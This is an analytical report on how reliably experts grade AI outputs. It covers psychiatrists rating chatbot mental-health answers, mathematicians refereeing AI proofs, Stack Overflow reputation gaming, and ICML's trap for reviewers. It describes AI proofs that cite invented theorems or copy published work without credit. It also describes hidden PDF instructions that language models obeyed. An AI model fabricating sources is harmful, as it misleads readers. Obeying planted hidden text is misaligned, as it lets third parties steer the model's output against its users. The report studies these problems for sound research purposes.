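| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 | 0.40 |

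Even the most reliable factor falls below the 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal manuscripts. The eight factors are also partly redundant. Ratings of severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the psychiatrists formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both.

The psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by the average distance between each rating and the mean of the three ratings. It was 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.60 for answers about hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Seven of the ten answers the psychiatrists disagreed on most concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.26 points.

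These distances also show that the psychiatrists' ratings were usually within about half a point of their shared average. Reliability was low partly because the answers were so alike. All three psychiatrists' average ratings for harm were between 3.9 and 4.8, near the safe end of the scale, so there were few dangerous answers to distinguish. The Norwegian Foundation Dam's reviewers also gave similar scores with low reliability. The psychiatrist study therefore suggests that psychiatrists cannot reliably rank answers from the models developers now have to train, which rarely give dangerous answers. It gives little reason to think that psychiatrists would disagree about an answer that told someone to stop taking essential medicine.

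### Different standards for the same answer

After the psychiatrists rated the answers, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and mostly passed answers that could not. Psychiatrist B cared whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually doesn't know.

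The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, the factor that covers how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. In the interview, C reported giving high grades only to answers that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues concluded that the psychiatrists had understood the task but were applying different clinical frameworks, each coherent and defensible. On this view, the disagreement reflects differences in values, and averaging the grades produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

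The interviews support this better than the statistics do. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take as a sign that one psychiatrist systematically scored low where another scored high. But a fixed difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. Suppose three judges ignore the answers and always give 4, 3 and 2. Any two ratings of the same answer then differ, while two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool sometimes match because they come from the same judge. Agreement is therefore worse than chance, and alpha is about −0.5. Similarly, C gave a 2 for boundaries in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers.

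On the severity scale that Jafari and colleagues published, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C gave the highest harm scores, so if C followed that scale, C saw the least harm of the three raters. Jafari and colleagues took the high scores to mean the opposite, and they describe C as seeing both the most harm and the least therapeutic value in the answers.

The wording of the scale may also have caused some of the conflict over boundaries. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role, and level 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description, so a lenient psychiatrist could round it up and a strict one could round it down. Coyne's advice to split annotation into dimensions would help by separating whether an answer reminds the user that it comes from an AI, which anyone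 can check, from whether every answer should do so, which is a question of values.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion among the psychiatrists would have helped. They argue that it might produce conformity, that one expert would have to give up a clinical philosophy, and that there may be no correct answer. These arguments are persuasive about whether a chatbot must always give the reminder, but they do not apply to whether a particular answer contains one.

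The effect on training depends on how the developer collects the ratings. If each psychiatrist compares pairs of answers, general strictness cancels out because it lowers the psychiatrist's view of both answers equally. If different psychiatrists score different answers and the developer pools the scores, an answer can gain or lose 1.69 points on boundaries depending on who read it.

Averaging also does not always produce a compromise. Suppose adding a reminder raises C's rating from 2 to 4 and leaves the other two ratings unchanged. The average rises by 0.67, so training will favour the reminder in every answer. The model learns C's rule because only C's rating changes when the reminder is added. Giving C a smaller weight reduces the gain but does not reverse it, unless the others dislike the reminder.

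The developer could not tell from credentials whom to favour. A had 4 years of clinical experience, B had 13 and C had 8. Weighting their ratings by experience gives B more than half of the total weight but only moves the average rating for boundaries from 3.16 to 3.13, because B's average lies between A's and C's. B's ratings for boundaries and empathy had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.05 for C, so the extra weight would mostly go to B's general impression of an answer.

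Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their framework before they start and storing it with their ratings. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits that service. These weights would express a choice about what the product should do, and the developer could defend them openly on that basis. They would work less well for a general chatbot, because its next user may be in danger or merely curious.

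A sample of three is enough to show that qualified experts can disagree this much even with a detailed scale and some practice. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for replication. The sample cannot show how common each framework is among psychiatrists, and because only one psychiatrist represented each framework, the study cannot separate the framework's effect from that person's habits. The psychiatrists also rated each answer only once, so the study could not measure how consistent each of them was. The confidence interval for overall reliability, 0.245 to 0.293, is narrow because there were many answers, and it is little guide to how another three psychiatrists would rate them.

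### Thirty mathematicians and 39 proofs

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that people have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the project's first formally graded round in *First Proof Second Batch*. They chose ten problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages, and gave four systems 24 hours to solve them without help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and organises its work. All four systems used models that were public in late May 2026. One system produced no solution to one problem because of a technical failure, which left 39 solutions to grade.

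The problem contributors suggested referees, and the organisers recruited three for each problem. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Each solution was labelled with a random animal name and assigned to two or three referees, who gave the most weight to mathematical correctness. An editorial board then used their recommendations to give each solution one of four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
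|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections concern style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. When referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors gave them a test for solutions with an error or gap. The revisions were minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the problem completely, without anyone needing to review the correction, and major otherwise. The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof needed at most minor revisions, however badly written. One solution to Problem 7 passed under this rule although its referees agreed that no journal would publish it as it stood.

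The editors' summaries make the referees' recommendations clear for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees were unanimous on 22 of these. They split between neighbouring grades on the other two, with one split between flawless and minor revisions and the other between major revisions and rejection. The summaries of the remaining 15 often describe broad agreement but do not give each referee's grade.

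The referees were unanimous on 56% of the solutions if they split on all 15, and on 95% if they split on none. Two people who drew grades at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree about 35% of the time, so kappa is roughly between 0.33 and 0.92. The low end matches the level of agreement between the NeurIPS committees, and the true figure is probably well above it.

Several features of the exercise made agreement easier. Five of the 19 rejected solutions included an admission that they were incomplete, and two others were attempts to prove something false. The referees also worked in the same building and could ask one another mathematical questions, though the organisers told them to make their own judgements. As with the NIH panels, referees who can confer may agree with one another but not with a second group, and First Proof did not convene one.

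Evaluators can avoid this problem by working separately. *RMA* (2026), a study of AI agents for research mathematics, had at least three experts per problem independently assess solutions to First Proof problems. The experts saw the solutions in random order without the systems' names, and had instructions to report uncertainty instead of guessing.

### Invented theorems and missing steps

The referees' reports are more useful than the grades for judging whether the verdicts were right, because they identify errors that other mathematicians can check. One solution to Problem 3 relied on a general comparison between two kinds of random sum. The referees constructed a counterexample, which disproves the comparison regardless of their reputations. Another solution to the same problem relied on a similar claim. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker version was an open conjecture,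 probably at least as hard as the famous conjecture behind the problem.

Some solutions contained invented sources. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 4 quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such statement, and all three referees noticed. A solution to Problem 10 contained an invented definition and cited a paper that predated the concept.

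Abouzaid and colleagues report that solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. The only justification for that step might be a reference to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. One solution to Problem 5 used a cited theorem as though it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a negligible set. The editors thought that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error.

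An expert who checks randomly chosen lines of a proof would mostly see sound work. Specialists know where the difficulty should be and can look there first. This knowledge is specific to a subfield, so a doctorate in mathematics is not enough to know which step of a proof in tropical geometry is hard.

The referees also found correct proofs that borrowed heavily without credit. One solution to Problem 2 adapted parts of a published paper line by line, even reusing the labels in its diagrams, but didn't cite it. The solution received a grade of "minor revisions" because the mathematics was sound. If the training reward were based only on the grade, this solution would have counted as a success.

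It is harder to establish how many errors the referees missed, because nobody planted known errors in the solutions the way researchers did with papers for the British Medical Journal. Other mathematicians can still check the published proofs and reports for mistakes.

### The same project with looser and stricter rules

In February 2026, the organisers of First Proof posted a first batch of ten problems online, and anyone could submit solutions and discuss them on a message board. The organisers did not grade this batch. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that they found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work people had done. The second batch was formally refereed, but Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding was still how hard AI solutions are to check.

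Without an agreed standard, experts can disagree about whether a solution is correct, as they did when Google DeepMind assessed its own first-batch solutions. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) consulted mathematicians about an AI agent's solutions to six problems. The experts were unanimous on five. On Problem 8, three outside specialists judged the preferred solution correct, but a mathematician at Google had doubts. The team asked more people, and in the end five experts judged the solution correct and two judged it incomplete.

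Feng and colleagues found almost no disagreement about the mathematics in the seven opinions. No expert had found an error, and most thought that two steps were sketchy. The experts disagreed about whether a proof with sketchy steps was "publishable after minor revisions", which was the team's definition of correct. First Proof later asked its referees whether somebody would need to review the repair, which addresses this uncertainty.

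The episode also shows that a small panel can easily miss a disagreement among experts. If a developer picked three of those seven experts at random, there would be a 29% chance that all three had called the proof correct. With two experts, the chance would be 48%. Feng and colleagues sought more opinions only when experts seemed less confident, so each unanimous verdict on the other problems came from just two to four experts.

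First Proof changed its grading again for the third batch, which it ran in October 2026 with newer models and human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate scores for each solution's correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. These scores distinguish a plagiarised proof from one with a small gap, which could previously receive the same grade. Each submission again had two or three referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a correct solution.

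A wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank page or an admitted partial result scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems and got three correct.

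First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The best system, a harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Referees scored citations and exposition separately. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores for exposition. A developer who trains on correctness alone would have no reason to fix either weakness, even though unclear exposition makes proofs harder for referees to check.

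### What makes agreement easier

The psychiatrists and the mathematicians worked under such different conditions that comparing them cannot isolate one cause. Still, four differences recur across these studies, and a developer can influence most of them.

How reliably experts judge a model's output depends partly on whether a fact can settle their disagreements. A counterexample ends an argument about a lemma. One of the psychiatrists remarked that there is no blood test for a good response, and the outcomes that matter, such as whether someone stays in treatment, appear months later. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance, so experience may not have shown the psychiatrists which of their standards works best. Labelling a question as factual does not ensure agreement. The psychiatrists agreed less on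 correctness (0.204) than on active listening, perhaps because the scale defined correctness partly by clinical experience and common sense.

A shared standard helps when experts see the same thing but describe it differently, as the DeepMind panel did. Mathematics competitions make the standard more detailed by dividing a proof into steps and fixing the points for each. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts independently graded 48 solutions from zero to seven using the official marking scheme, then discussed their differences and agreed on one grade for each. Their independent grades were close enough for the researchers to use the agreed grades as the reference for testing AI graders. However, the people who write a marking scheme must anticipate what a good solution looks like, and a strong model may take a route they never considered.

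Experts who run out of time have to judge by appearance. Thirty referees worked for two days to produce between 78 and 117 reports, which allowed half to three-quarters of a day for each. The retail expert whom Dzieza interviewed had three and a half hours for a whole task. Even the First Proof referees could not always finish comfortably. One called a proof essentially flawless but "quite difficult to check line-by-line", and another estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair a solution to Problem 10.

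The mathematicians also had a reference solution, which the psychiatrists lacked. First Proof's referees compared the AI proofs with the human ones, which showed them where the main difficulty lay. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports that when its developers asked GPT-5.5 Pro to review their own rejected solution to Problem 8, the model first recommended minor revisions. After reading the human proof, it recommended major revisions and recognised that the missing part was substantial. This is one case, and AI graders may be more lenient than people. *QEDBench* (2026), a test of AI graders on university-level proofs, found that they systematically gave higher scores than human experts did. Still, a human referee without the reference proof could make the same mistake.

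Experts who have a reference solution can still accept an unfamiliar one. In the second batch, ProofCouncil solved Problem 5 by a new method and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless.

Open problems have no such solution to consult. Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers and asked those researchers to assess the results. Of the 21 who replied, five judged their solutions complete, and two found theirs promising but had not finished verifying them. Another two said ProofCouncil had correctly solved easier problems than the ones they had meant to ask, a mismatch that an outside expert might not have noticed. A member of the ProofCouncil team contributed one of the problems and sent the solution to three outside specialists, who judged the argument "likely correct".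 The specialists and the team member needed to do further work together to confirm most of it.

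## What reputation scores measure and how they are gamed

The psychiatrists' credentials gave a developer no reason to trust one of them over another. A reputation score might provide a reason, because it reflects how other people received someone's past work. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has given its users public scores since 2008. Researchers have studied what raises those scores, and users have had years to learn how to inflate them.

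### How Stack Overflow awards points

Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the company's workplace product, defines reputation as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". An upvote on a question or an answer earns its author 10 points, and a downvote takes away 2. Whoever asked a question can accept one answer, which earns them 2 points and the answerer 15. Small accepted edits to other people's posts earn 2 points each, up to a lifetime total of 1,000. Users can offer their own points as a bounty for an answer. Users can earn at most 200 points a day from votes and edits, but acceptances and bounties do not count towards that limit.

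Users of Stack Overflow and its sister sites gain privileges as they earn reputation points. A list on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss how the sites work, gives the thresholds as 15 points to vote up, 125 to vote down, 2,000 to edit other people's posts without review, 3,000 to vote to close questions and 10,000 to get moderators' tools. The score therefore already works as a set of weights, since a user below a threshold has no weight in that kind of decision.

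Suppose one programmer spends eight hours tracing a rare fault in a database driver. The asker accepts the answer and three people upvote it, which earns 45 points. Another programmer spends the same eight hours answering 48 beginners' questions, and each answer gets an acceptance and one upvote. The acceptances earn 720 points. The upvotes would earn 480, but the daily limit reduces that to 200. The total is 920 points, about 20 times what the hard answer earned.

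| Contribution | Points | Equivalent in hard answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard answer, accepted, three upvotes | 45 | 1 |
| Two easy answers, each accepted with one upvote | 50 | 1.1 |
| Question with 100 upvotes | 1,000 | 22 |
| 500 small edits, the lifetime limit | 1,000 | 22 |
| Question with 6,808 upvotes | 68,080 | 1,513 |

The last row uses the vote count of a real question. Upvotes depend heavily on how many people share a problem. Few people share a rare problem, and even fewer can tell whether an answer to it is right. A developer training a capable model needs help with these rare problems, but answering them earns the least credit.

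The schedule also reflects what the company wants to encourage. Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) announced a cut in the reward for an upvoted question from 10 points to 5, because the company considered answers more valuable. *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019) announced a return to 10, on the grounds that a good question takes skill too. Both changes applied to past votes. The company expected the second to raise the scores of about 2.4 million people, an increase that required no new knowledge.

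In *A Dusting of Gamification* (Joel on Software, 2018), Stack Overflow co-founder Joel Spolsky describes reputation as a way to recognise and thank people for contributing. For that purpose, it is reasonable to reward 48 helpful answers more than a single difficult one. The total becomes misleading when other people read it as a measure of skill.

### Where high scores come from

Even without cheating, a high score can come from something other than good answers. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise? No!* (2021), Wang, German and colleagues studied 93,053 users who had at least 1,000 points in March 2017 and had belonged to the site for more than a year. For each user, they worked out how many points came from questions, answers, edits and bounties.

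Of these users, 78.5% earned most of their points from upvotes on answers, and 13.8% from upvotes on questions. One user had 38,202 points, 89% of them from a single question. In a separate random sample of 50,000 users with 100 to 1,000 points, 22% had earned most of their points by asking questions.

These figures are probably too low for today's scores, because an upvoted question earned only 5 points at the time. It now earns 10, so anyone who got more than a third of their points from questions under the old rule would get more than half from questions today. For example, a user with 400 points from questions and 600 from answers would now have 800 from questions and 600 from answers.

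A few popular answers can also make up a large share of a user's score. For the typical user in the study, the best answer supplied 12% of all points and the best five supplied 29%, while 35% of answers earned nothing. One answer had 27,928 upvotes, worth 279,280 points, and only 105 users had more than that from everything they had posted.

Wang and colleagues propose a *v-index* to reduce this effect. A user has an index of v after posting v answers with at least v upvotes each. Someone with one answer with 1,000 upvotes has an index of 1, while someone with 20 answers with 20 upvotes each has an index of 20. The index rewards consistency, but it still counts votes, so the programmer who solves rare faults also scores low on it.

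The study is weaker evidence about skill than its title suggests, because nobody tested the users' programming. A person who asks an excellent question may also be an excellent programmer. The results still show that a high score does not have to come from answering questions, so reputation alone is an unsafe measure of skill. Wang and colleagues think the score is more reliable among users with the highest reputations. The share of points from upvoted answers rises with reputation until about 40,000 points and then levels off.

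### Reputation collectors

Some users appear to choose which questions to answer based on how easily they can earn reputation points. Roy, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Reputation Collectors in Community Question Answering (CQA) Sites*, searched for such users on nine Stack Exchange sites, using posts up to the end of 2015. They classed an answer as low-quality if its votes summed to zero or less. They then selected users who had at least five low-quality answers accepted and who mostly answered people with below-average reputation.

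These "reputation collectors" made up 1.05% of users on average across the nine sites and posted 18.88% of the low-quality answers. Their share of low-quality answers ranged from about 12% on Code Review to 27% on Electronics. On Programmers, the site the researchers studied most closely, 161 collectors among 176,587 users wrote 14.8% of the low-quality answers.

The contrast between 1.05% and 18.88% exaggerates the problem. Most registered users post no bad answers because they rarely post anything. On Programmers, 9,686 people had written at least one low-quality answer, and the collectors were 1.7% of that group. Prolific users also write a large share of all answers. A fair test would compare the collectors' share of bad answers with their share of all answers.

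The definition is also partly circular, since only people who wrote answers that counted as low-quality could be classed as collectors. An answer may have no votes because few people read it, and its acceptance suggests that it helped at least one person. Some collectors may have been patiently teaching beginners.

Answers to duplicate questions provide better support. Stack Exchange closes questions that repeat earlier ones, and members are supposed to link to the existing answer, but linking earns no points. Of the 161 collectors on Programmers, 148 had answered duplicates. They made up 3.7% of the people who answered duplicates but wrote 17.8% of those answers. This behaviour fits a search for easy points, though a patient teacher might also answer duplicates.

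Roy and colleagues also identified 122 "caretakers", whose accepted answers had at least three votes and who mostly answered people with above-average reputation. The average collector had 494 points and the average caretaker 380, so a developer who weighted people by their scores would give the collector 30% more influence. This comparison may be unreliable, because the caretakers wrote about 48 answers each and so would have earned less than 8 points per answer, which is oddly low for a group selected for popular answers.

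### Six kinds of fraud

Collectors follow the rules. To find out how people break them, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts from two sites where users discuss Stack Overflow and its network. They drew the posts at random from 8,551 search results and found descriptions of fraud in 74. They sorted these into six types:

- In a voting ring, members upvote one another's posts.
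- Bounty gaming includes awarding a bounty to a friend instead of the best answer.
- Revenge voting means downvoting someone's posts because of a grudge.
- Badge hunters downvote a question to −5 and then upvote a friend's answer to it, because the site gives a badge for a good answer to a bad question.
- Edit gaming means making trivial edits for 2 points each.
- A closing ring is a group that flags someone's questions for closure.

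The published version, *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2024), reduces the six types to four. Voting rings were the most common type in the first version, but the researchers had found the posts by searching for "voting ring". The catalogue therefore shows what people try but gives little evidence of how often they try it.

A voting ring can gain reputation quickly. A new account starts with 1 point and gets 15 for an accepted answer, so a single acceptance by a friend unlocks upvoting. If five friends each post five answers a day and upvote all of one another's, each gets 20 upvotes and reaches the daily limit of 200 points. After ten days, they can edit other people's posts without review. If nobody has noticed the ring after 50 days, they have access to moderators' tools.

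Bounties let users transfer reputation to each other. One post in the study describes a high-scoring user who placed bounties on three questions to give a friend enough reputation for moderation powers. The friend's new score reflected the donor's past work. Revenge voting and closing rings instead lower a rival's score. If scores determine weights that must add up to one, this raises everyone else's influence.

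### What a voting ring looks like

A voting ring leaves a pattern that a computer can search for. Each user can be drawn as a dot, with a line between two users for every answer one has given the other. Votes would be better, but Stack Overflow does not publish who voted for whom. Most people answer strangers, so their lines spread widely, while members of a ring have many lines among themselves and few to anyone else.

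To find such groups, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared the number of lines between two users with the number that chance would produce. If user i has kᵢ lines in total, user j has kⱼ, and the whole network has m, then

excess lines between i and j = actual lines − kᵢkⱼ / 2m

In a network of 50,000 lines, two users who have 13 lines each, all with each other, would have only 0.0017 lines between them by chance (13 × 13 / 100,000). Two users with 1,000 lines each would have 10 by chance, so 13 lines between them would be unremarkable. The Louvain algorithm divides the network into groups to make the total excess over chance within them as large as it can.

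The researchers then flagged groups that had no links to outsiders and met a further test, such as members answering each other's questions at least eight times, each time within 24 hours. A separate algorithm looked for individual users whose scores had jumped between two quarterly copies of the site's data. To judge the flags, the researchers checked whether Stack Overflow had removed or reversed votes for the flagged users. Precision is the share of flagged users who had votes removed or reversed.

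| What the algorithm looks for | Users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated group, 8 or more answers, all within 24 hours | 111 | 0.73 |
| Isolated group, 10 or more answers, all accepted | 69 | 0.69 |
| Isolated group with nearly identical questions | 81 | 0.41 |
| Score gain above 29 times the average | 20,566 | 0.61 |
| Score gain above 66 times the average | 7,380 | 0.86 |
| Score gain above 131 times the average | 1,858 | 0.87 |

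The results for groups are fairly convincing, partly because 54% of the groups in the first row consisted entirely of users who had votes removed. But about 30 of the 111 flagged users had no votes removed. They may have escaped notice, or they may have been colleagues who sat near each other and answered each other's questions.

The results for sudden jumps are harder to trust. The average gain in a quarter was about 15 points, so the highest threshold is a little under 2,000 points. The programmer who earned 920 points a day from beginners would pass it in three days. According to a help page reproduced in the study, Stack Overflow also removes votes when voters close their own accounts. If one vote in a hundred disappeared for such reasons, someone with 200 upvotes would have an 87% chance of losing at least one, so honest people with high scores would often appear guilty.

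Other numbers in the study fit this innocent explanation. The flagged users with removals had about twice the reputation of those without. Those the jump algorithm flagged averaged 19,190 points and had lost an average of 147, less than 1%. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some removals have innocent causes and describe the users only as probable frauds.

A developer who looked for rings among expert checkers could mistake honest specialists for one. The specialists in a small subfield work mainly with one another, so they form an isolated, densely connected group, and they answer quickly because they know the material. Checking the work of capable models requires people from such groups.

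### When votes carry weight

On Stack Overflow, an upvote from a newcomer is worth the same 10 points as an upvote from the most respected user. A system could instead give more weight to votes from people with high scores. Google's PageRank did this for web pages, treating links as votes. EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks, applied a similar idea to the trustworthiness of users.

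Let all scores add up to 1. In each round, every user passes on 85% of their score, divided among the people they vote for, and the system distributes the remaining 15% from a fixed base. User i's score is

rᵢ = 0.15pᵢ + 0.85 × Σⱼ rⱼvⱼᵢ

where pᵢ is the user's share of the base and vⱼᵢ is the share of user j's votes that goes to i. The system repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

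Suppose there are N users with equal shares of the base. A user who receives no votes scores 0.15/N. Now suppose n users form a ring, vote only for one another and receive no votes from outside. Their combined score R is 0.15n/N from the base plus 0.85R from their own votes, so R = n/N. Each member then scores 1/N, which is 6.7 times the score of a user without votes. The members can also raise their combined score by opening more accounts, because each new account brings its own share of the base.

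EigenTrust prevents this by dividing the base only among a few accounts that the organiser already trusts. A ring of fake accounts with no votes from outside then gets nothing from the base, so its combined score R satisfies R = 0.85R and must be zero, however many accounts it contains.

The protection fails if a trusted person makes a mistake. Suppose an expert holds 10% of the total score and gives a tenth of their votes to a member of the ring. The ring then receives 1% of the total score from the expert, and its own share R is given by R = 0.85(R + 0.01), or about 5.7%. An honest newcomer who received the same votes and passed them on to outsiders would have only 0.85%. The ring's share is 6.7 times larger because its score never leaves the group.

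Weighting votes by reputation therefore limits the influence of outsiders but amplifies the mistakes of insiders. The scores depend on whom the organiser trusted at the start. If those people all learned the same mistaken rule, they will vote for others who follow it, and a specialist who has noticed the mistake may end up with a low score. The algorithm cannot distinguish agreement on a mistaken rule from agreement on a correct one.

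Some software projects have recently adopted a simpler form of trust that spreads from person to person. Willison (2026) describes Vouch, which the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto created because AI had made it easy to submit worthless code. A newcomer cannot contribute to a project that uses Vouch until an existing contributor vouches for them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. Like EigenTrust, Vouch stops an attacker from getting in by opening many accounts, but leaves the project exposed to one careless or dishonest insider.

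### Reviewers with careers at stake

Experts who submit papers to academic conferences can gain more than a badge by cheating, because publications affect their jobs. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. Authors who are also reviewers can agree to bid for one another's papers and recommend acceptance. This is a voting ring that involves fewer votes, since three favourable reviews may be enough to get a paper accepted.

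Random assignment makes such a deal harder to carry out, but it helps less with more specialised work because fewer people are qualified to review it. Suppose an author has four accomplices among a conference's 8,000 reviewers. If the conference picks three reviewers at random from all 8,000, the chance that at least one is an accomplice is about 0.15%. If only 49 are qualified to judge the paper, including all four accomplices, and the conference picks from those 49, the chance rises to 23%.

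Paid experts who grade one another's rubrics could also game their reputation scores. Two friends could approve each other's work, and a platform that needs a lawyer from one narrow specialty may have few other graders to choose from.

Experts can also break the rules alone, by having a language model do the work. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a post by conference organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), describes how ICML, another large machine-learning conference, set a trap for such reviewers in 2026. Some reviewers were under a policy that banned language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable.

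The organisers hid text in each paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader but readable by a language model, with instructions to include two phrases in the review. They drew each pair at random from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instructions and mentioned them.

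They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The conference deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer supplied with each paper under the conference's reciprocal system had broken the ban.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, a total that includes those written under the permissive policy, where the organisers took no action. The true rate of forbidden use was almost certainly higher. The trap worked mainly on reviewers who gave a model the whole PDF and pasted in its answer. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but reviewers could remove the phrases by rewriting the text. The method was also public for almost the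 whole review period.

Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews, and some may have been better than what the reviewer would have written alone. But even good reviews from a model are a problem for an organiser who wants several independent opinions. Suppose ten equally accurate checkers grade an answer, but four secretly submit the same model's grade and the other six make independent errors. The variance of the average is then (6 + 4²)/100, or 22% of one checker's variance, so the developer has paid for ten grades that are worth about 4.5 independent ones.

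In AI training, the borrowed judgement may also come from a model closely related to the one the developer is training. The reward then includes the mistakes that the developer paid experts to keep out, recorded as expert judgement.

Evidence about paid graders is mostly anecdotal. Dzieza's interviews show that some of them secretly use chatbots, but not how many. ICML's experience suggests that professional standing does little to prevent this. Its reviewers were researchers working under their own names, many with a paper of their own at risk, and they had accepted the rule in advance. Paid graders have a stronger reason to use chatbots if they earn more by finishing sooner.

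### What the defences cost

In *More Voting Anomalies*, Stack Overflow says it cancels suspicious votes every day and deletes sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that someone uses to vote for themselves. It keeps its exact tests secret so that users cannot work around them. As a result, an honest user who loses points cannot see which rule they broke, and outsiders cannot judge how often the tests are wrong.

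A developer could covertly check paid experts by mixing in seed questions or planting phrases as ICML did. Each seed question takes up expert time without producing new training data. If experts earn $400 an hour and one item in ten is a seed, the developer spends $40 of each hour's pay on checking. Planted phrases cost less, but they only detect copying, so they would miss an expert who reads a chatbot's verdict and then types the same grade.

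Punishing reviewers also causes problems for the people who rely on them. ICML's organisers had to delete reviews in the middle of the process, and chairs sometimes had to find replacements. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. The organisers also warned that reviewers whose papers had been rejected might stop responding. A developer who dismisses a rare specialist for using a chatbot may have nobody else to ask.

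Waiting before awarding points gives an organiser time to find fraud. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues examined when Stack Overflow acted against groups that exchanged at least eight quick answers. Among groups in which at least one member had lost votes, the company had acted against 80% before the group's last answer and 87% within two weeks. A two-week delay would therefore have kept most of these groups from benefiting, with little downside for a forum.

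A longer delay can also reveal whether the answer was any good. In June 2026, Stack Overflow launched a platform where AI programs that write code can share solutions. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) explains that programs and people who later meet the same problem report what worked and what they had to change. Those reports are harder to fake than an immediate upvote if they come from people with no connection to the author. But the problem has to recur and someone has to be able to try the solution, so this method suits software better than a legal memo about one client's dispute. In medicine, if a developer waited months for patients' outcomes, it might have replaced the model by then.

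Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts. On the new platform, owners of AI programs must log in with their Stack Overflow accounts, and the platform ties each program's contributions to its owner's existing reputation (Stack Overflow, 2026), so the owner has something to lose if the program posts nonsense. But the owner earned that reputation by writing answers personally, often years ago, so it is weak evidence that the program is accurate. There are also far fewer new posts from which to update the scores. According to Tech Times, new questions on the main site fell from more than 200,000 a month in 2014 to under 10,000 by late 2025.

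Identity checks on paid experts have a similar gap. A recruiter can confirm that an applicant holds a real licence, but the applicant may then share their account or pass the grading to an assistant or a chatbot. Closer monitoring, such as screen recording, would help but might drive away senior experts who have other ways to earn money.

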